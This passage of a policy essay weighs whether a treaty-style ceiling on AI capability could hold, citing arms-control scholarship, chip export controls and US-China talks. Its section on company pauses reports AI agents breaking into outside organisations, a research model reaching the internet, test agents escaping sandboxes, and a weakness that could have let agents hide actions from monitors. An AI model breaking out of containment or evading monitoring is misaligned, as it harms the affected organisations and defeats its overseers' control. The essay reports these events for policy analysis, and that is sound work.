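| 10% chance of success per period | 2.8 × S | 9.1 × S |
| 50% chance of success per period | 1.2 × S | 1.9 × S |

Better detection more than triples the prize that the deal can withstand when cheating takes a long time to pay off, but raises it by only about 60 percent when cheating pays off quickly. An AI ceiling under which a violator could seize a data centre and train a forbidden system within weeks would be in the bottom row, so good monitoring would help it less than it helped the nuclear test bans. G would also be very large, since superintelligence might give its owner a decisive advantage.

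Large data centres are about as hard to hide as battleships, but their use is as hard to judge as that of an aircraft factory, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the dilemma states face when they want to limit the military use of such technologies without limiting valuable civilian ones. To tell the two apart in a data centre, inspectors would have to look at code or at the work the chips are doing, which could reveal a company's methods or a military's plans.

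Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that a government could change its software after inspectors leave, much faster than it could build another missile. They suggest continuous monitoring, limits built into the hardware, or tools that verify what a program does without revealing its contents. Engineers would have to develop such tools further before a treaty could rely on them. Counting chips would reveal fewer secrets, which is a good reason to base a ceiling on compute despite the other faults of that approach.

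### How few have to agree

The Cold War treaties needed the consent of only two superpowers, which Lamberth and Scharre see as a major reason for their success. A ban on a technology that more countries can use needs more signatures. By this standard, a ceiling on AI adopted soon would start in a good position, because only one company or a few can do the most advanced work at several stages of the AI chip supply chain. When the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, it could also block chips made in other countries, because their manufacturers relied on American equipment. Lamberth and Scharre also think that controls on large-scale computing can work despite some smuggling, since a violator needs thousands of chips.

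The concentration may not last. Lamberth and Scharre warned in 2023 that export controls would give companies a reason to do without American technology. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they may buy under American licences, because they were developing their own. He thought the Chinese companies were probably many years behind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, but he was defending American policy and had a reason to exaggerate the gap.

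A trained model is also easy to copy because it is software, and running one takes much less computing power than training it. Lamberth and Scharre report that free equivalents of two leading OpenAI models, the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared after 14 and 15 months. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model, but someone leaked it. Under a human-level ceiling, such copies would be legal, and they would spread capable research assistants to countries and groups outside the agreement. A single leak of a forbidden model would be worse because every other country could then copy it, whereas an illegal battleship built by one country under the naval treaty didn't give the others a battleship.

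### Substitutes and visible harm

Of the conditions that helped bans last, an AI ceiling best meets the need for substitutes, because people could still use and sell AI up to human level. Leaving substitutes legal has helped other bans. The 1963 test ban treaty still allowed underground nuclear tests. The ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently still lets armies use lasers that dazzle them temporarily, which Scharre and Lamberth give as part of the reason the ban has held.

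Human-level AI might be enough for most businesses, but it would not be enough for a government whose rival had the same systems, since that government would want an advantage. Building legal human-level systems would also keep developers close to the ceiling, as building warships of just under 10,000 tons kept navies close to their limit.

Visible harm has helped start bans more than preserve them. Fear of fallout helped bring about the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing but did not keep it in place. Governments negotiated the nuclear treaties after Hiroshima had shown what the weapons did, but they would have to adopt an AI ceiling before anyone had seen a superintelligent system. The case for a ceiling also takes much longer to explain than the danger of nuclear weapons.

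AI caused some visible harm in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These incidents make it easier to believe that AI can escape control, though they caused far less suffering than nuclear fallout.

Dickens gives the best argument for expecting public support. He says that people already dislike AI and will dislike it much more if it takes their jobs, perhaps enough to outweigh the economic incentive to continue. He cites no polls. Unemployment would certainly be visible, but it would be caused by AI below the ceiling. Angry voters might therefore demand limits on replacing workers, which a government could impose without stopping anyone from building stronger systems.

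### Pauses that AI companies have tried

Three pauses by AI companies in 2026 are the only direct evidence of how a halt in AI development works.

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its next model was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
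| Anthropic, August | Apparently, break-ins by its models during tests | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI gave two reasons for the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. They were the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety. Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

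The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the agents found no easy way out that would also have hidden them from its monitors. OpenAI then fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

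Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve its restart of frontier AI training. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had done earlier in the year. They found a weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

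These pauses resemble the recombinant DNA pause more than an arms treaty. Each company stopped for a specific safety problem and resumed after strengthening its containment, while rivals were free to continue. The pauses show that a company will accept some delay after an embarrassing incident. They are poor evidence about whether a ceiling could last for years, because none of them limited how capable the next model could be.

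Anthropic's policy on pausing may be more informative. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it weakened that promise, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Dickens expects of a company acting alone. It also fits James Morrow's study of 48 wars from 1900 to 1991, which Lamberth and Scharre cite. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

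### Where American and Chinese talks stand

A ceiling would have to include at least the United States and China, and in December 2026 they were not negotiating one. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would be by November. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

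On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported his warning against illusions about the two countries' differences. Sharing test methods would help a later agreement, since both sides would need to be able to recognise a dangerous model.

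The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the regional summit there that he opposed global rules that might restrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how it would check this.

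The United States and China continued to compete over chips. The United States had just tightened its restrictions, including on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China threatened to retaliate. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026).

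The American and Chinese armed forces are a little further along. Their officers met in Shanghai in November to discuss unsafe encounters, and the two sides are working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, though disagreements within the American government have slowed it. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as seeking "strategic stability". Agreements on accidents are far easier to reach than a ceiling on AI because neither side gives up any capability. They may still help the two sides reach a ceiling, since Scharre and Lamberth find that successful arms control often builds on earlier agreements.

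### Which condition should move the failure rate most

Of all the conditions, the value of exceeding the limit should do the most to change an AI ceiling's failure rate, by raising it. Scharre and Lamberth's ranking and the past cases both support this. The long-lasting bans mostly covered things that their parties had little use for or could get in another way. A human-level ceiling would forbid what might be the most valuable technology yet, just when everyone could see its value.

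History doesn't show how large the adjustment should be. The ten treaty ceilings failed in law at a rate of 4.8 percent a year. At that rate, a ceiling has a 79 percent chance of lasting five years and a half-life of 14 years. If the greater temptation doubled the rate, the chance would fall to 62 percent and the half-life to about seven years. If good substitutes and concentrated chip supply halved it, the chance would rise to 89 percent and the half-life to 29 years. Neither the doubling nor the halving comes from data, so the range mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the judgement about value.

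Coe and Vaynman would put more weight on monitoring. In their model, a deal can last even when the gains from cheating are large and the parties distrust each other, if monitoring catches cheating at once. On that view, a way to verify training runs without exposing secrets would help sustain a ceiling more than any change in how much governments want stronger AI. But monitoring helps less in the model when a violator could succeed quickly, which is a reason to doubt that it could sustain a ceiling on AI.

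Supporters of a long pause would leave the historical failure rate roughly where it is, because they think people overrate the temptation, as they did with nuclear power. Dickens accepts that the temptation would be great but hopes that public anger would be greater. If he is right, the failure rate would depend on how long voters stayed angry. Past cases offer little help with that, since none of the banned technologies had put large numbers of people out of work.
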